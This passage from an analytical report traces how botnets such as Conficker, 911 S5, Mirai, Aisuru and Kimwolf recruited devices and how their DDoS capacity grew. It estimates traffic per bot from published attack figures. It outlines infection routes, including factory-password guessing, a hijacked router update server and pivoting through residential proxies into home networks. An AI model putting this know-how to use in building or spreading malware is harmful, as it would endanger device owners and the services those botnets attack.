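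Conficker grew somewhat more slowly in countries with faster broadband (a correlation of −0.30). Fast connections probably don't protect PCs, and Asghari and colleagues suspect that richer countries had both better broadband and better-maintained PCs. If faster connections did help the worm spread, the effect was too small to outweigh those other differences between countries.

### Why the vulnerable pool shrank

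By 2010 Conficker had infected most of the machines it could reach, so its later decline is a rough measure of how fast the number of reachable machines fell. A PC that was cleaned but not secured could be infected again, so a lasting decline required owners to secure their machines or stop using them. Three changes made that more likely, even for owners who knew nothing about botnets.

Microsoft turned on the Windows firewall by default in Service Pack 2, a large 2004 update to Windows XP. A worm scanning from outside could then no longer reach many of the services it needed, even if they had a flaw. The Rendon Group quotes a Microsoft report that described the 2008 flaw as apparently the first in Windows "in several years" that a worm could exploit. Storm's operators had by then turned to email. The timing suggests that breaking into PCs from outside had become harder, but Service Pack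 2 may not fully explain the shift. Schneier notes that the people who wrote the older worms wanted fame, and fast worms attracted attention, which operators running a business had reason to avoid.

Automatic updates fixed flaws that the firewall did not protect against and delivered removal tools to PCs whose owners would never have looked for them. However, the Rendon Group notes that some security updates would not install on copies of XP without Service Pack 2, so those PCs could lack both the patch and the default firewall.

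Replacing old PCs removed old weaknesses. Conficker, for example, could not infect Windows 7. But Asghari and colleagues found that in many countries infections fell more slowly than the market share of XP and Vista, apparently because the owners of infected PCs were less likely than average to upgrade. A forecast based on the average replacement rate would therefore overestimate how quickly a botnet will disappear.

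Even this slow decline could have outweighed better broadband. If the operators had kept control but recruited no other machines, each bot's upload speed would have had to rise by about 60% a year to keep Conficker's attack capacity constant. Household upload speeds are unlikely to have risen that fast for several years in a row. The device base grew throughout, but the worm could not infect most of the new PCs. An improving environment can therefore reduce a threat, provided the improvements include security and reach people who make no effort to get them.

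### 911 S5, a botnet that users installed themselves

Better PCs did not end PC botnets altogether. The U.S. Department of Justice's *911 S5 Botnet Dismantled and Its Administrator Arrested in Coordinated International Operation* alleges that the operators of 911 S5 hijacked millions of home Windows computers between 2014 and July 2022, well after Conficker's peak. Authorities arrested the alleged administrator in May 2024 and seized 23 domains and more than 70 servers, some of which belonged to an attempt to relaunch the service.

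According to the indictment, the operators distributed malware through VPN programs, which people install to hide their location or browse more privately, and through bundles that included pirated software. A firewall does little against a program the owner chose to install, and even a fully patched PC will usually run it. Microsoft's improvements had made it harder to infect a PC without its owner's help, but operators who could get owners to install the malware still had plenty of machines to recruit.

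FBI Director Christopher Wray called 911 S5 "likely the world's largest botnet ever", and the Justice Department linked it to more than 19 million IP addresses. SiliconANGLE's *Department of Justice says it has taken down a large botnet* (2024) cautions that addresses are not the same as computers. Conficker's sinkhole recorded 223 million addresses in 2009 alone, though the highest estimate of that botnet's size was 15 million machines. The two address counts may rest on different methods, but 911 S5's 19 million addresses do not support Wray's claim. That figure is also a total over several years, so it is a poor measure of how many PCs were available at one time.

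The operators also had a different business, selling access to the PCs as a residential proxy service. This allegedly brought in about $99 million from 2018 to July 2022, or roughly $22 million a year. Criminals used the household IP addresses to get past fraud checks, and the US government traced 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to them, with losses above $5.9 billion. Filing such a claim takes a believable IP address and very little bandwidth. Flooding a target from the same PCs could harm the proxy business by slowing the owners' connections and getting their addresses onto blocklists.

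Worms that spread from PC to PC without the owner's help lost many of the machines they could infect, and none of the record DDoS attacks since 2016 with a known source came mainly from hijacked home PCs. But enough PCs stayed infected for botnet operators to move into a profitable trade in household IP addresses. It is uncertain whether the total number of hijacked PCs fell, because the counts for Storm, Conficker and 911 S5 measure different things.

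This change in business began well before 911 S5. Storm's operators were tricking users and sending spam in 2007, and Conficker's operators sold fake antivirus software in 2009. Both groups had to do new work to keep making money from PCs. An operator who still relied on Conficker's original method after 2010 would have had fewer machines each year, no matter how many computers people bought.

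## How did Mirai build an attack network from cameras and routers?

While Microsoft was making Windows PCs harder to infect, other manufacturers were selling cameras, video recorders and routers without the same protections. Many of these devices accepted remote logins from anywhere on the internet, and their owners had never changed the factory password. In August 2016 a program called Mirai began hijacking them by trying common factory passwords. By late September it had infected more than 200,000 devices, and its operators had used them to launch the largest DDoS attacks on public record at that point.

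*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructs the botnet's first seven months from traffic records, samples of the malware and logs from its victims.

### How Mirai spread

Each Mirai bot looked for other devices to infect by contacting internet addresses at random. When a device offered a remote login, the bot tried a few entries from a built-in list of 62 username and password pairs. If one worked, the bot reported the device to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began its own search while it waited for attack orders, so the botnet kept adding devices without further work by the operator.

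An earlier program, BASHLITE, had already infected similar devices using six usernames and 14 passwords. Mirai's authors extended the list to cover more consumer routers and other household devices, and wrote a faster search. They also designed it to shut down rival programs on any device it infected. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports that Mirai wiped out the variants of one rival, Qbot, whose operators Mirai's apparent authors had taunted on hacker forums.

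The pool of vulnerable devices also predated Mirai. In 2012, the operator of the Carna botnet used factory passwords to hijack about 420,000 devices for a survey of the internet. That is more than Mirai held for most of its first seven months, although the two counts may not be comparable. Device sales between 2012 and 2016 probably enlarged the pool, but it was apparently big enough for a botnet of Mirai's size in 2012. Nobody had used it for attacks on Mirai's scale until 2016.

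### Counting the infected devices

The researchers observed Mirai mainly through a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses where Merit Network, a US network operator, recorded all incoming traffic. Because Mirai's bots picked addresses at random, about one in 840 of their probes landed there. The researchers could distinguish these probes from other traffic by a distinctive feature.

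Like the researchers who tracked Conficker, those who measured Mirai relied on hourly counts, taking the number of devices that were searching at the start of each hour. Counting addresses over the whole period would have greatly overstated the botnet's size. Over seven months the telescope received Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the highest hourly count of devices.

Other sources provided data that the telescope could not. Regular scans of the whole internet helped identify the makes of infected devices, and decoy devices attracted new versions of the program. Akamai ran software that imitated a bot and collected operators' orders. Akamai and the internet company Dyn also supplied addresses used in attacks. Google compared the telescope's list of addresses with its own record of an attack and reported what share matched.

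### The first day

On 1 August 2016 a single server at a US hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. The botnet appeared forty minutes after the scan ended. The telescope detected 834 infected devices within a minute, 11,000 within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

Antonakakis and colleagues give the initial doubling time as 75 minutes in one place and 76 in another. The figure may be an average over the whole 20 hours, since growth from one device to 64,500 in that time works out at one doubling every 75 minutes. But the botnet grew much faster at the start. After the first ten minutes, it doubled only about two and a half times in the rest of the 20 hours, or about once every eight hours. The opening burst suggests that the server had already found many vulnerable devices during its scan. If so, the 75-minute figure overstates how fast the bots recruited one another.

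Even when it was doubling every 75 minutes, Mirai spread more slowly than older worms such as Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes, and Blaster, which doubled every nine. The researchers suggest that guessing passwords may have been inefficient, the devices too weak to search quickly for new targets, or the program installing Mirai unable to keep up.

### From 300,000 devices to 600,000 and back

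Mirai levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September 2016, peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

Bursztein's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes more than 600,000 infections to factory passwords, but the timeline in the study he co-wrote does not support this. The passwords had produced at most half that number by September. The second surge began on 26 November, when one operator started exploiting a flaw in the system internet providers use to manage their customers' routers. The surge was active growth because it came from this new method.

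The new version's spread was also brief. It crashed 900,000 routers belonging to customers of Deutsche Telekom, a German provider, as it tried to infect them. The company could update the routers remotely and soon patched them. Infections elsewhere also fell. Telefónica Colombia, which had more infected customers than any other network in September, saw the number drop by 98.5%. The researchers suspect that some network operators took action against Mirai.

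Individual infections were easily lost even without such action. Mirai deleted its own file after starting, to make itself harder to find, so restarting a device removed it. But the device kept its factory password, so another bot could find it and infect it again. Automatic recruitment could therefore maintain a large botnet from short infections, but only while enough devices still accepted their factory passwords.

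### Which devices, and where?

Most of the infected devices that the researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. Dahua, Huawei and ZTE were among the manufacturers with the most infected devices. The proportions are uncertain because Mirai closed many of the services that researchers use to identify a device's make. The researchers could label only 31.5% of the responses they collected. Early press reports described a botnet of cameras and recorders and understated the number of routers, perhaps because later versions of Mirai infected more of them.

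Mirai's geographic distribution differed from that of the earlier PC worms. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had 41.5% of the infected devices on 21 September 2016. The United States alone had accounted for 43.9% of Code Red's infections and 42.9% of Slammer's. The pattern had changed again by October 2025, when KrebsOnSecurity reported that the Aisuru botnet drew most of its traffic from devices on US providers' networks.

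The number of exposed devices in a country poorly predicted how many Mirai infected there. The researchers compared Mirai's victims with a July 2016 count of all devices that offered Telnet logins, which Mirai initially used to spread.

| Country | Share of devices offering Telnet | Share of Mirai infections |
|---|---|---|
| China | 22.5% | 6.5% |
| Brazil | 7.9% | 15.0% |
| Vietnam | 1.8% | 12.5% |
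| Colombia | 1.7% | 14.0% |

Infections were about 28 times as common in Colombia as in China, relative to the number of exposed devices. The researchers suggest this is because some manufacturers sold more devices in the worst-affected regions. The pool of vulnerable devices therefore depended more on the passwords a few companies chose and where their products sold well than on the total number of connected devices.

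### The attack on Krebs

On the evening of 20 September 2016, the operators of Mirai flooded KrebsOnSecurity, the website of cybercrime journalist Brian Krebs, with traffic. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) first put the peak at 665 Gbps, then revised it to about 620 Gbps. Akamai, which protected the site, later settled on 623 Gbps. The largest attack it had handled before reached 363 Gbps, and Akamai thought that attack had used amplification.

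Akamai found no reflection or amplification in the attack on Krebs. According to Akamai's Martin McKeay, attackers couldn't have forged the source of much of the traffic in the usual way. He concluded that they controlled a very large number of hijacked machines, possibly hundreds of thousands.

The evidence that the machines belonged to Mirai is strong. Akamai gave the researchers a sample of 12,847 addresses from an attack on the site, and the telescope had recorded 96.4% of them searching for new devices in Mirai's distinctive way. The site withstood the first flood, but after Akamai withdrew its free protection, it was offline for nearly four days, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

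### The attack on OVH

Mirai's operators attacked OVH, a French hosting company, the same week. OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, reported two simultaneous floods of 799 and 191 Gbps, a total of 990 Gbps. According to TechRadar's *Here's how security cameras drove the world's biggest DDoS attack ever*, he counted 145,607 cameras and video recorders in the botnet and estimated that it could send more than 1.5 Tbps. OVH did not report receiving that much traffic.

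Some accounts put the attack above 990 Gbps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Web Host Hit by DDoS of Over 1Tbps* reports that the floods eventually passed 1 Tbps, and MalwareTech's *Mapping Mirai* (2016) gives 1.1 Tbps. APNIC's *The rise of packet rate attacks* (2024) also calls Mirai the first botnet to generate more than 1 Tbps, but it draws on the work of OVH's own engineers, so it is not independent confirmation.

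OVH did not take part in the academic study. Bursztein considers OVH's device count consistent with the researchers' observations but notes that its traffic figure is well above any they saw in other Mirai attacks. That gap may be why some lists of record attacks give 623 Gbps for 2016. If OVH's figure is right, the record grew only 2.5-fold between Mirai and the 2017 attack on Google, rather than fourfold.

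### The attack on Dyn

On 21 October 2016, an attack on Dyn, which ran DNS servers for Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and many other websites, made those sites hard to reach. The attacker was probably targeting only gaming services, since several of the Dyn servers he attacked handled addresses for Sony's PlayStation network and he attacked other gaming services the same day.

Reports put the attack traffic at 1.2 Tbps, but Threatpost quotes Dyn's Scott Hilton as saying the company could not verify this. Dyn did report attack traffic at 40 to 50 times its normal volume, excluding what its defences and other providers had filtered out.

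Hilton also said the attack had at first seemed to involve far more machines because ordinary computers kept repeating their requests when Dyn's servers stopped answering. This legitimate traffic came from millions of addresses. Dyn's revised estimate was up to 100,000 attacking devices. The telescope had recorded about 71% of the attacking addresses as Mirai bots, compared with 96% in the attacks on Krebs, so machines outside Mirai may have taken part.

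### How much did each device send?

Dividing an attack's traffic by the number of devices gives the average that each one delivered, but an error in either figure distorts the average.

| Attack | Peak traffic | Attacking devices | Average per device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krebs | 623 Gbps, measured by Akamai | 24,000, Akamai's count | 26 Mbps |
| OVH | 990 Gbps, reported by OVH | 145,607, OVH's count | 6.8 Mbps |
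| OVH, claimed capacity | 1.5 Tbps, not observed | 145,607, OVH's count | 10.3 Mbps |
| Dyn | 1.2 Tbps, unverified | up to 100,000, Dyn's estimate | not reliable enough to calculate |

The average traffic per device differs by a factor of almost four between the Krebs and OVH attacks, even though the same botnet carried out both within days. Akamai's count of 24,000 devices in the Krebs attack, which KrebsOnSecurity (2016) reports, is harder to accept than OVH's count of about 145,000. It implies an average of 26 Mbps per device, and Klaba estimated that individual devices sent between 1 and 30 Mbps, so nearly all of them would have had to send close to the maximum. Google, which took over the protection of Krebs's site, recorded 158,839 addresses in a single minute of an attack on 25 September, which is close to OVH's count. If about 145,000 devices had also taken part in the first attack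 on Krebs, each would have sent an average of about 4 Mbps.

The best available estimate for 2016 therefore seems to be roughly 7 Mbps per device. It relies on one victim's measurements, and some of the 145,607 devices may have been inactive at the peak, in which case the active ones averaged more than that.

Antonakakis and colleagues had a different reason for thinking the devices were slow. Most sent less than 250 bytes per second while searching for new victims, whereas Slammer's PCs had sent about 6,000 times as much. The researchers took this as a sign of weak processors or poor connections, but warned that the measured rate was an underestimate because bots interrupted their searches to try passwords and carry out orders. The attack on OVH suggests that connections were not the main problem, because even 1 Mbps, the bottom of Klaba's range, is 500 times the typical search rate.

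### Why weak devices were enough

Sending a flood of meaningless packets takes little computing power, so a camera with a cheap processor can fill much of its owner's upload capacity. Roland Dobbins of Arbor Networks, a company that sells protection against DDoS attacks, told Infosecurity Magazine that such devices often had fast connections, insecure factory settings and unpatched flaws. Their owners rarely interacted with them and so were unlikely to notice an infection. Cameras and routers also stay on day and night, so a larger share of the bots is available to attack at any moment.

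Mirai did not need an unusual number of devices. Srizbi, a PC-era spam botnet, had about 400,000 bots, and Conficker had infected millions of machines. Faster home connections made a botnet of Mirai's size much more powerful than it would have been in the 1990s. Sending 34 kilobits per second each over dial-up modems, 145,607 home computers would have produced about 5 Gbps. At 6.8 Mbps each, the same number of devices produced 990 Gbps, 200 times as much.

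That 200-fold difference was passive growth, since Mirai's developers did nothing to speed up anyone's broadband. Recruiting the devices did take new work, but surprisingly little, because the developers improved an existing method and applied it to a pool of devices that manufacturers had been adding to for years.

Mirai could perform amplification attacks, but its operators rarely used them because direct floods were powerful enough. Of the attack orders that the researchers collected, 2.8% used amplification, compared with 74% of attacks by DDoS-for-hire services in an earlier study.

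### What happened when the author released the code?

On 30 September 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum and announced his retirement. Anyone could then copy the program and run their own botnet. Over the following months, Antonakakis and colleagues identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure with one another. Some groups attacked similar targets, which suggests that some operators ran more than one group, so there were probably fewer than 33 operators.

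Operators of different Mirai versions were all looking for much the same devices. Their versions removed competing infections, so operators often gained devices by taking them from each other. They also attacked each other's infrastructure. Mirai floods targeted 47 of the 484 command servers that the researchers observed.

The number of botnets consequently grew much faster than the number of infected devices. The number of devices briefly doubled when botnets exploited the router flaw, then fell below its September level, while several competitors replaced the original botnet. If 33 botnets had shared the 600,000 devices equally at the peak, each would have had about 18,000, less than a tenth of the original botnet's size in September. The real division was less even, but Bursztein notes that very few variants grew large enough to take down major websites. At the average traffic per device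 in the OVH attack, 600,000 devices could have delivered about 4 Tbps, but only if one operator had controlled them all.

Bots must look up the addresses of their command servers, so the number of lookups roughly indicates a botnet's size. The botnet that attacked Dyn was the largest successor to the original. At one large US internet provider, it reached 61,440 lookups on its busiest day, compared with 58,335 for the original. By this measure it was hardly bigger, although the provider saw only a small part of a botnet concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia.

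Operators gained surprisingly little by improving the code. The researchers found 48 new sets of usernames and passwords in samples collected between November 2016 and February 2017, while total infections fell steeply from a brief peak. One botnet ranked only 19th of the 33 by number of lookups, even though its operators kept adding passwords. The botnet that attacked Dyn ranked first, though its samples showed no signs of development. Luck, timing or its operator's skill may explain its success. Because so many operators were competing for the same devices, one who worked harder could gain a larger share without increasing the total number infected.

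Sharing the code still led to damage that a single botnet might not have done, because several operators could attack their own targets at the same time. The researchers recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. Some operators ran DDoS-for-hire services, and many of the targets were game servers. Daniel Kaye, who ran the version that crashed Deutsche Telekom's routers, later admitted that a Liberian internet provider had paid him $10,000 to attack its competitor, Lonestar Cell.

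### The guilty pleas

In January 2017, Krebs named Paras Jha, a Rutgers University student, as the probable author of Mirai. Kaye pleaded guilty in Germany that July and received a suspended sentence of a year and a half. In December, the US Justice Department unsealed guilty pleas by two of Mirai's co-authors, as KrebsOnSecurity reported. Bursztein names Jha and Josiah White and mentions a third person who also pleaded guilty.

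The convictions did not secure the devices or remove the copies of the code that other people already had. Other operators kept building botnets from variants of Mirai for years after Anna-senpai announced his retirement. Some of the devices' weaknesses are very old. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* counts more than 500,000 machines on the internet that still report running Boa, a small web server that its developers discontinued in 2005. Owners generally can't replace a component like this themselves, so they have to wait for the manufacturer to issue an update, which never comes for discontinued products.

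## Did attacks grow after Mirai because of more devices, faster lines or new methods?

The 29.7 Tbps flood of October 2025 carried 30 times as much traffic as Mirai's attack on the hosting company OVH nine years earlier. Estimates of the number of bots behind it range from 300,000 to 4 million. If the lowest estimate is right, most of the growth came from each bot sending more traffic, whereas the highest would mean that almost all of it came from having more bots, each sending about as much as a hijacked camera did in 2016. Data from individual attacks suggest that the two causes contributed about equally.

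### Aisuru

The Chinese security company XLab first described the Aisuru botnet in August 2024, when the botnet's operators attacked the platforms that distribute the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*. Its developers built on Mirai's leaked code and infected the same kinds of device as Mirai had. An anonymous informant quoted in XLab's *The Most Powerful Ever?* (2025) says three people ran Aisuru, one writing the malware, another finding vulnerabilities and the third selling the service.

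Much of their recruitment relied on old weaknesses. XLab lists 14 flaws that Aisuru used to spread, three of which have identifiers from 2013. But in June 2024 the operators also began exploiting a flaw in Cambium Networks routers that had no patch at the time.

Aisuru's fastest early growth allegedly came from an attack on Totolink, a maker of cheap routers. According to the informant, one of the three broke into a server that Totolink used to distribute software updates. Routers that requested an update then received a malicious script that infected them. The botnet soon passed 100,000 devices.

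XLab could not verify who was involved, but its own data were consistent with the account. The operators registered a domain to distribute the script on 25 April 2025, and within a month the domain was among the 700,000 most popular in the world. The hole in Totolink's server has since been closed, but the botnet stayed at around 300,000 devices.

Aisuru also gained from the loss of Rapper Bot, a botnet that had competed for the same devices. In August 2025 US authorities charged its alleged operator and seized its command servers. The remaining botnets quickly divided up Rapper Bot's devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025). Aisuru's operators needed no new method to take over these bots, which someone else had already recruited.

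By late September, Aisuru's operators were showing off attacks of more than 22 Tbps. On 6 October they sent 29.6 Tbps at a server built to measure such attacks. The test lasted a few seconds, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that it probably involved several botnets with the same owners, which is one reason not to divide the traffic of the record attacks by the size of Aisuru alone.

### Kimwolf and the way into home networks

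Kimwolf, a related botnet that became known in October 2025, spread mainly to cheap Android TV boxes. Home routers normally block uninvited connections from the internet, so the random scanning that Mirai used to spread could not reach boxes behind them. Kimwolf's operators got past the routers by using residential proxies.

A customer of a residential proxy service sends a web request to the company, which passes it to a phone or TV box in somebody's home. The device forwards the request to the website, where it arrives from an ordinary household's address. The software that does this often comes hidden in a free app or game, and some manufacturers of unofficial TV boxes install it before the boxes are sold. Either way, the device relays strangers' traffic from inside the home network.

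The proxy companies were supposed to stop customers from contacting the relaying device or other devices in the home, but many of their restrictions were easy to get around. Kimwolf's operators used the proxies to look for devices that accepted commands without a password. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) gives the example of a guest whose phone contains hidden proxy software. Once the guest joins the household's WiFi, an attacker can infect a TV box and a digital photo frame through the phone, and both stay infected after the guest leaves.

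*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by Synthient, a small company that tracks proxy networks, describes how many devices this method could reach. Synthient examined the pool of IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy service that was apparently the largest at the time. It found that 67% of the Android devices in the pool accepted commands without a password, and its scans found about 6 million vulnerable addresses. Kimwolf's operators usually infected a new device within minutes after it joined the pool.

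Synthient's founder, Benjamin Brundage, told KrebsOnSecurity that Kimwolf almost doubled in a week in early December. After one attempt to disable its command servers, he saw it grow from almost nothing back to two million devices in a couple of days. IPIDEA closed the route on 28 December, after Synthient warned it and ten other proxy companies. IPIDEA blamed an old module used for testing and denied any association with Aisuru.

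The sources disagree about whether the same group ran Aisuru and Kimwolf. XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* attributes both to one group because they shared a signing certificate and a single script installed both. In January 2026, KrebsOnSecurity thought different groups were responsible, and that it had probably blamed Aisuru for some of Kimwolf's activity. Two months later, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Aisuru had been used to seed Kimwolf, which is closer to XLab's account.

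Synthient credits the 29.7 Tbps attack to Kimwolf, whereas Cloudflare credits it to Aisuru, so the arithmetic depends on which attribution is used. XLab suspects that Kimwolf took part in many of the attacks that Cloudflare attributed to Aisuru, and may have led them. Adding the two botnets' device counts together would count some devices twice, because XLab found both botnets on some of the same devices.

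### How much did each bot send?

The capacity formula applies to these attacks because the bots sent the traffic directly. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, explains that bots of this type cannot forge their source addresses, partly because the malware lacks the necessary privileges on the device. The bots therefore can't bounce traffic off open servers, although attackers occasionally combined them with other services that did.

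The table divides 29.7 Tbps by different numbers of bots and compares the results with the attack on OVH, in which 145,607 devices sent an average of 6.8 Mbps each. The last column uses logarithms to split the 30-fold growth in attack traffic between the number of bots and the traffic from each.

| Assumed number of bots | Average traffic per bot | Increase in number of bots | Increase in traffic per bot | Share of growth from more bots |
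|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 99 Mbps | 2.1-fold | 14.6-fold | 21% |
| 500,000 | 59 Mbps | 3.4-fold | 8.7-fold | 36% |
| 1 million | 30 Mbps | 6.9-fold | 4.4-fold | 57% |
| 2 million | 15 Mbps | 14-fold | 2.2-fold | 77% |
| 4 million | 7.4 Mbps | 27-fold | 1.1-fold | 97% |

Below about 800,000 bots, higher traffic per bot explains more of the growth than the number of bots does, and above that it explains less.

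### Which estimate is best?

The estimate of 300,000 comes from a screenshot of Aisuru's control panel, which enemies of its operators leaked in spring 2025. It showed more than 300,000 active bots. XLab still considered the number correct in September, and KrebsOnSecurity used the same figure in October, probably from the same source. A control panel is a good source in that it shows the bots that are connected and can receive orders. But this screenshot was several months old by October, and the people who leaked it wanted the authorities to take Aisuru seriously.

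An average of 99 Mbps is also hard to believe for these devices. Many cheap cameras, recorders and routers have network ports that cannot send more than 100 Mbps, however fast the household's connection is. If all the bots had such ports, almost every one would have had to send at close to its limit to reach that average. A minority of much faster machines could have raised the average, but then the typical home device would have sent far less than 99 Mbps.

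Cloudflare put Aisuru at about 500,000 hosts in a brief that used data from late September to early November. It reported that the botnet had doubled in four weeks, which is roughly consistent with a starting point of 300,000, XLab's figure. Cloudflare also saw large numbers of new addresses join the attacks between 3 and 9 October, but it did not explain how it converted addresses into hosts.

Yoachimik and Pacheco, also writing for Cloudflare, estimated that Aisuru had 1 to 4 million infected hosts in the third quarter of 2025, but they gave no method. Cloudflare gave the same range for the fourth quarter, this time for Aisuru and Kimwolf together, and described the devices as mainly Android TVs. If the earlier range also included Kimwolf's devices, it may not contradict the estimate of 500,000 for Aisuru.

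Kimwolf's size is better documented. XLab took over one of the domains that Kimwolf's bots used to find their command servers, and counted the addresses that made contact. It counted 1.83 million on 4 December. That count was unusually complete because someone had disabled other parts of the command system and the bots were searching for a replacement. XLab concluded that Kimwolf had infected more than 1.8 million devices. Synthient estimates about 2 million.

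But both estimates date from two months after the 29.7 Tbps attack, and Synthient describes massive growth in the meantime. They are more relevant to the November record of 31.4 Tbps and to a December attack of nearly 30 Tbps. XLab and a cloud company confirmed that Kimwolf took part in the December attack. Two million bots would have had to send about 16 Mbps each to produce the November record.

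But not all of them would have taken part. According to XLab, a cloud company recorded 450,000 addresses in an attack involving Kimwolf on 23 November, equal to about a quarter of the 1.8 million devices XLab believed were infected. The rest may have been switched off, sold to proxy customers or held back. A botnet of two million devices could therefore launch an attack from only half a million, and much of the dispute over size may come from comparing infected devices with attacking ones.

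A per-device comparison with Mirai should use the number of devices active at one time in the newer botnet, not the total of 4 million infected. OVH's Mirai figure of 145,607 is closer to an active count, because it covers only the devices its founder had observed in the attacking botnet, not everything that all versions of Mirai had infected. Dividing the 2025 record by 4 million would therefore make the new bots look slower than they were.

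### Counting addresses during an attack

The most useful evidence comes from attacks where the victim published both the traffic and the number of sources. On 24 October 2025, an attack on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, reached 15.72 Tbps and nearly 3.64 billion packets per second, as Security Affairs' *Microsoft mitigated the largest cloud DDoS ever recorded, 15.7 Tbps* reports. Microsoft traced the traffic to more than 500,000 IP addresses, mainly on home connections, and attributed the attack to the Aisuru botnet.

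| Attack | Peak traffic | Sources | Average per source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVH, September 2016 | 0.99 Tbps | 145,607 devices | 6.8 Mbps |
| Azure, reported January 2022 | 3.47 Tbps | about 10,000 | 347 Mbps |
| Azure, October 2025 | 15.72 Tbps | over 500,000 addresses | at most 31 Mbps |

Counting IP addresses can overstate or understate the number of devices. A count over a long period includes the same device several times as its address changes, as happened with Storm and Mirai. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week for roughly 2 million devices, or six per device. Few addresses change during a single short attack. The count is then more likely to be too low, because all the devices in a home usually share one address.

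The address may be a better unit than the device for measuring the effect of faster broadband. Two infected cameras in the same house share its upload capacity as well as its address, so the second adds little once the first has filled the line. The 31 Mbps average is an estimate of what a household contributed, however many of its devices took part.

The attack on Azure was about 16 times as large as the one on OVH. It came from at least 3.4 times as many sources, with up to 4.6 times as much traffic per source. On the logarithmic measure, about 45% of the growth came from more sources and 55% from more traffic per source.

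If the bots in the 29.7 Tbps attack also averaged 31 Mbps, about 945,000 took part. That is far above the leaked figure for Aisuru and just below Cloudflare's range. More bots would then account for 55% of the growth since the OVH attack, and higher traffic per bot would account for the rest. This calculation depends on two attacks a few weeks apart having used similar devices, which nobody has shown.

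The Kimwolf attack of 23 November offers a rough check. It reached 2.3 billion packets per second, or about 5,100 from each of the 450,000 addresses. Dobbins gives 540 to 750 bytes as the default packet size for these botnets, and the Azure attack's figures imply 540. With packets of that size, each address would have sent an average of 22 to 31 Mbps. If the attackers used much smaller packets to overload routers, as they sometimes did, that average would be lower.

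The victims' measurements may also miss some of the traffic. After a flood of more than 15 Tbps against TCPShield, which protects Minecraft servers, one specialist told KrebsOnSecurity that the botnet had probably sent more than the target received, because the networks in between could not carry it all. If that also happened to Azure, the average bot sent more than calculated.

### Could cloud servers explain the growth?

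Cloud servers, whether hijacked or rented, usually have much faster connections than homes. A server with a 1-gigabit-per-second connection could send as much traffic as 147 of the devices in the OVH attack. Cloudflare found cloud servers among Aisuru's hosts, so a small number of them could have raised the average traffic per device considerably.

If the botnet had 300,000 bots and its home devices still sent only 6.8 Mbps each, about 28,000 gigabit servers would have been enough to bring the total to 29.7 Tbps. Those servers would have made up 9% of the bots and sent 94% of the traffic. Faster home broadband would then explain very little of the growth, even though the average traffic per bot had risen more than 14-fold.

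The 3.47 Tbps attack reached such an average. *Microsoft Mitigated Record-Breaking 3.47 Tbps DDoS Attack on Azure Customers* quotes Microsoft's estimate of about 10,000 sources, or an average of 347 Mbps each. Few households could have uploaded that much at the time, so the sources were more probably servers, either controlled by the attackers or open servers that reflected the traffic.

However, the evidence about Aisuru points mostly to home connections. In logs of an attack on 8 October, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic belonged to US internet providers. Among these, AT&T's customers sent the most, followed by those of companies such as Comcast and Verizon. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the provider that collected the logs saw 500 gigabits per second coming from Comcast's network alone. Some broadband companies had trouble serving their other customers because so much attack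 traffic was leaving their networks.

Cloud servers therefore probably made the 2025 record attacks larger without supplying most of the traffic. Nobody has published their share, but even 5,000 servers with gigabit connections could have sent 5 Tbps, about a sixth of the October record and more than any attack in the table of records before late October 2024.

### Was the extra traffic per bot passive growth?

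Microsoft says attackers are "scaling with the internet itself". According to Security Affairs, Microsoft's explanation is that attacks grow as home fibre connections get faster and household devices more powerful. This is an argument for passive growth, and the higher traffic per source in the attack Microsoft reported supports it. Traffic per source rose from 6.8 to 31 Mbps over nine years, which is about 18% a year, or a doubling roughly every four years.

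The estimate of 300,000 bots would require upload speeds to have improved much faster, by about 34% a year for nine years, while four million bots would require only 1% a year. Broadband may have improved at any of these rates in particular places, so we can't work out the number of bots from national averages. The relevant upload speed is that of homes with insecure devices, and those homes were not in the same countries in 2016 and 2025.

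Mirai's bots were concentrated in South America and Southeast Asia, whereas much of Aisuru's traffic came from the United States. If the infected American homes had faster lines than the homes in Mirai's main countries, the average bot's connection speed would have risen without any household upgrading its line.

Cloudflare compares a 12 Tbps flood to 56,075 typical US home connections, which implies 214 Mbps for each. It does not say whether this is download or upload speed, and on many home connections upload speed is only a fraction of download speed. The comparison gives a sense of the flood's size but is a poor guide to how many homes took part.

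According to Dobbins, developers also enhanced Aisuru and similar botnets to send substantially more traffic per bot than earlier versions of Mirai, though he does not say how much more. Better software could double the traffic from a camera that had been using half of its line's capacity, without any change to the camera or the line. The increase would look the same as one caused by faster broadband.

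Most of these complications make 18% a year too high an estimate of passive growth, but one could make it too low. Recent versions of Aisuru measure each bot's upload speed and report it to the operator, and XLab believes they do this to choose good bots for the proxy business. If the operators kept the fastest bots for proxy customers, the speeds of the bots left for attacks would understate what the infected homes could send.

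The proxy business also explains why the operators might care about a bot's connection. Kimwolf's sellers offered unlimited proxy traffic for $1,400 a month, and Synthient thinks early sales helped pay for servers and outside developers. Most of Kimwolf's commands concerned proxy traffic, not attacks. The growing market for household IP addresses gave operators a reason to recruit far more devices than an attack required. KrebsOnSecurity attributes part of that growth to companies collecting data for AI projects.

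### What would Mirai have gained by waiting?

Passive growth can be estimated for a hypothetical operator who kept using his 2016 methods and always had 145,607 bots. If better lines and devices accounted for all of the increase to 31 Mbps per bot, his attack capacity would have risen from 0.99 to about 4.6 Tbps by October 2025. This large gain would have put him between the records of September and late October 2024, but far below 29.7 Tbps.

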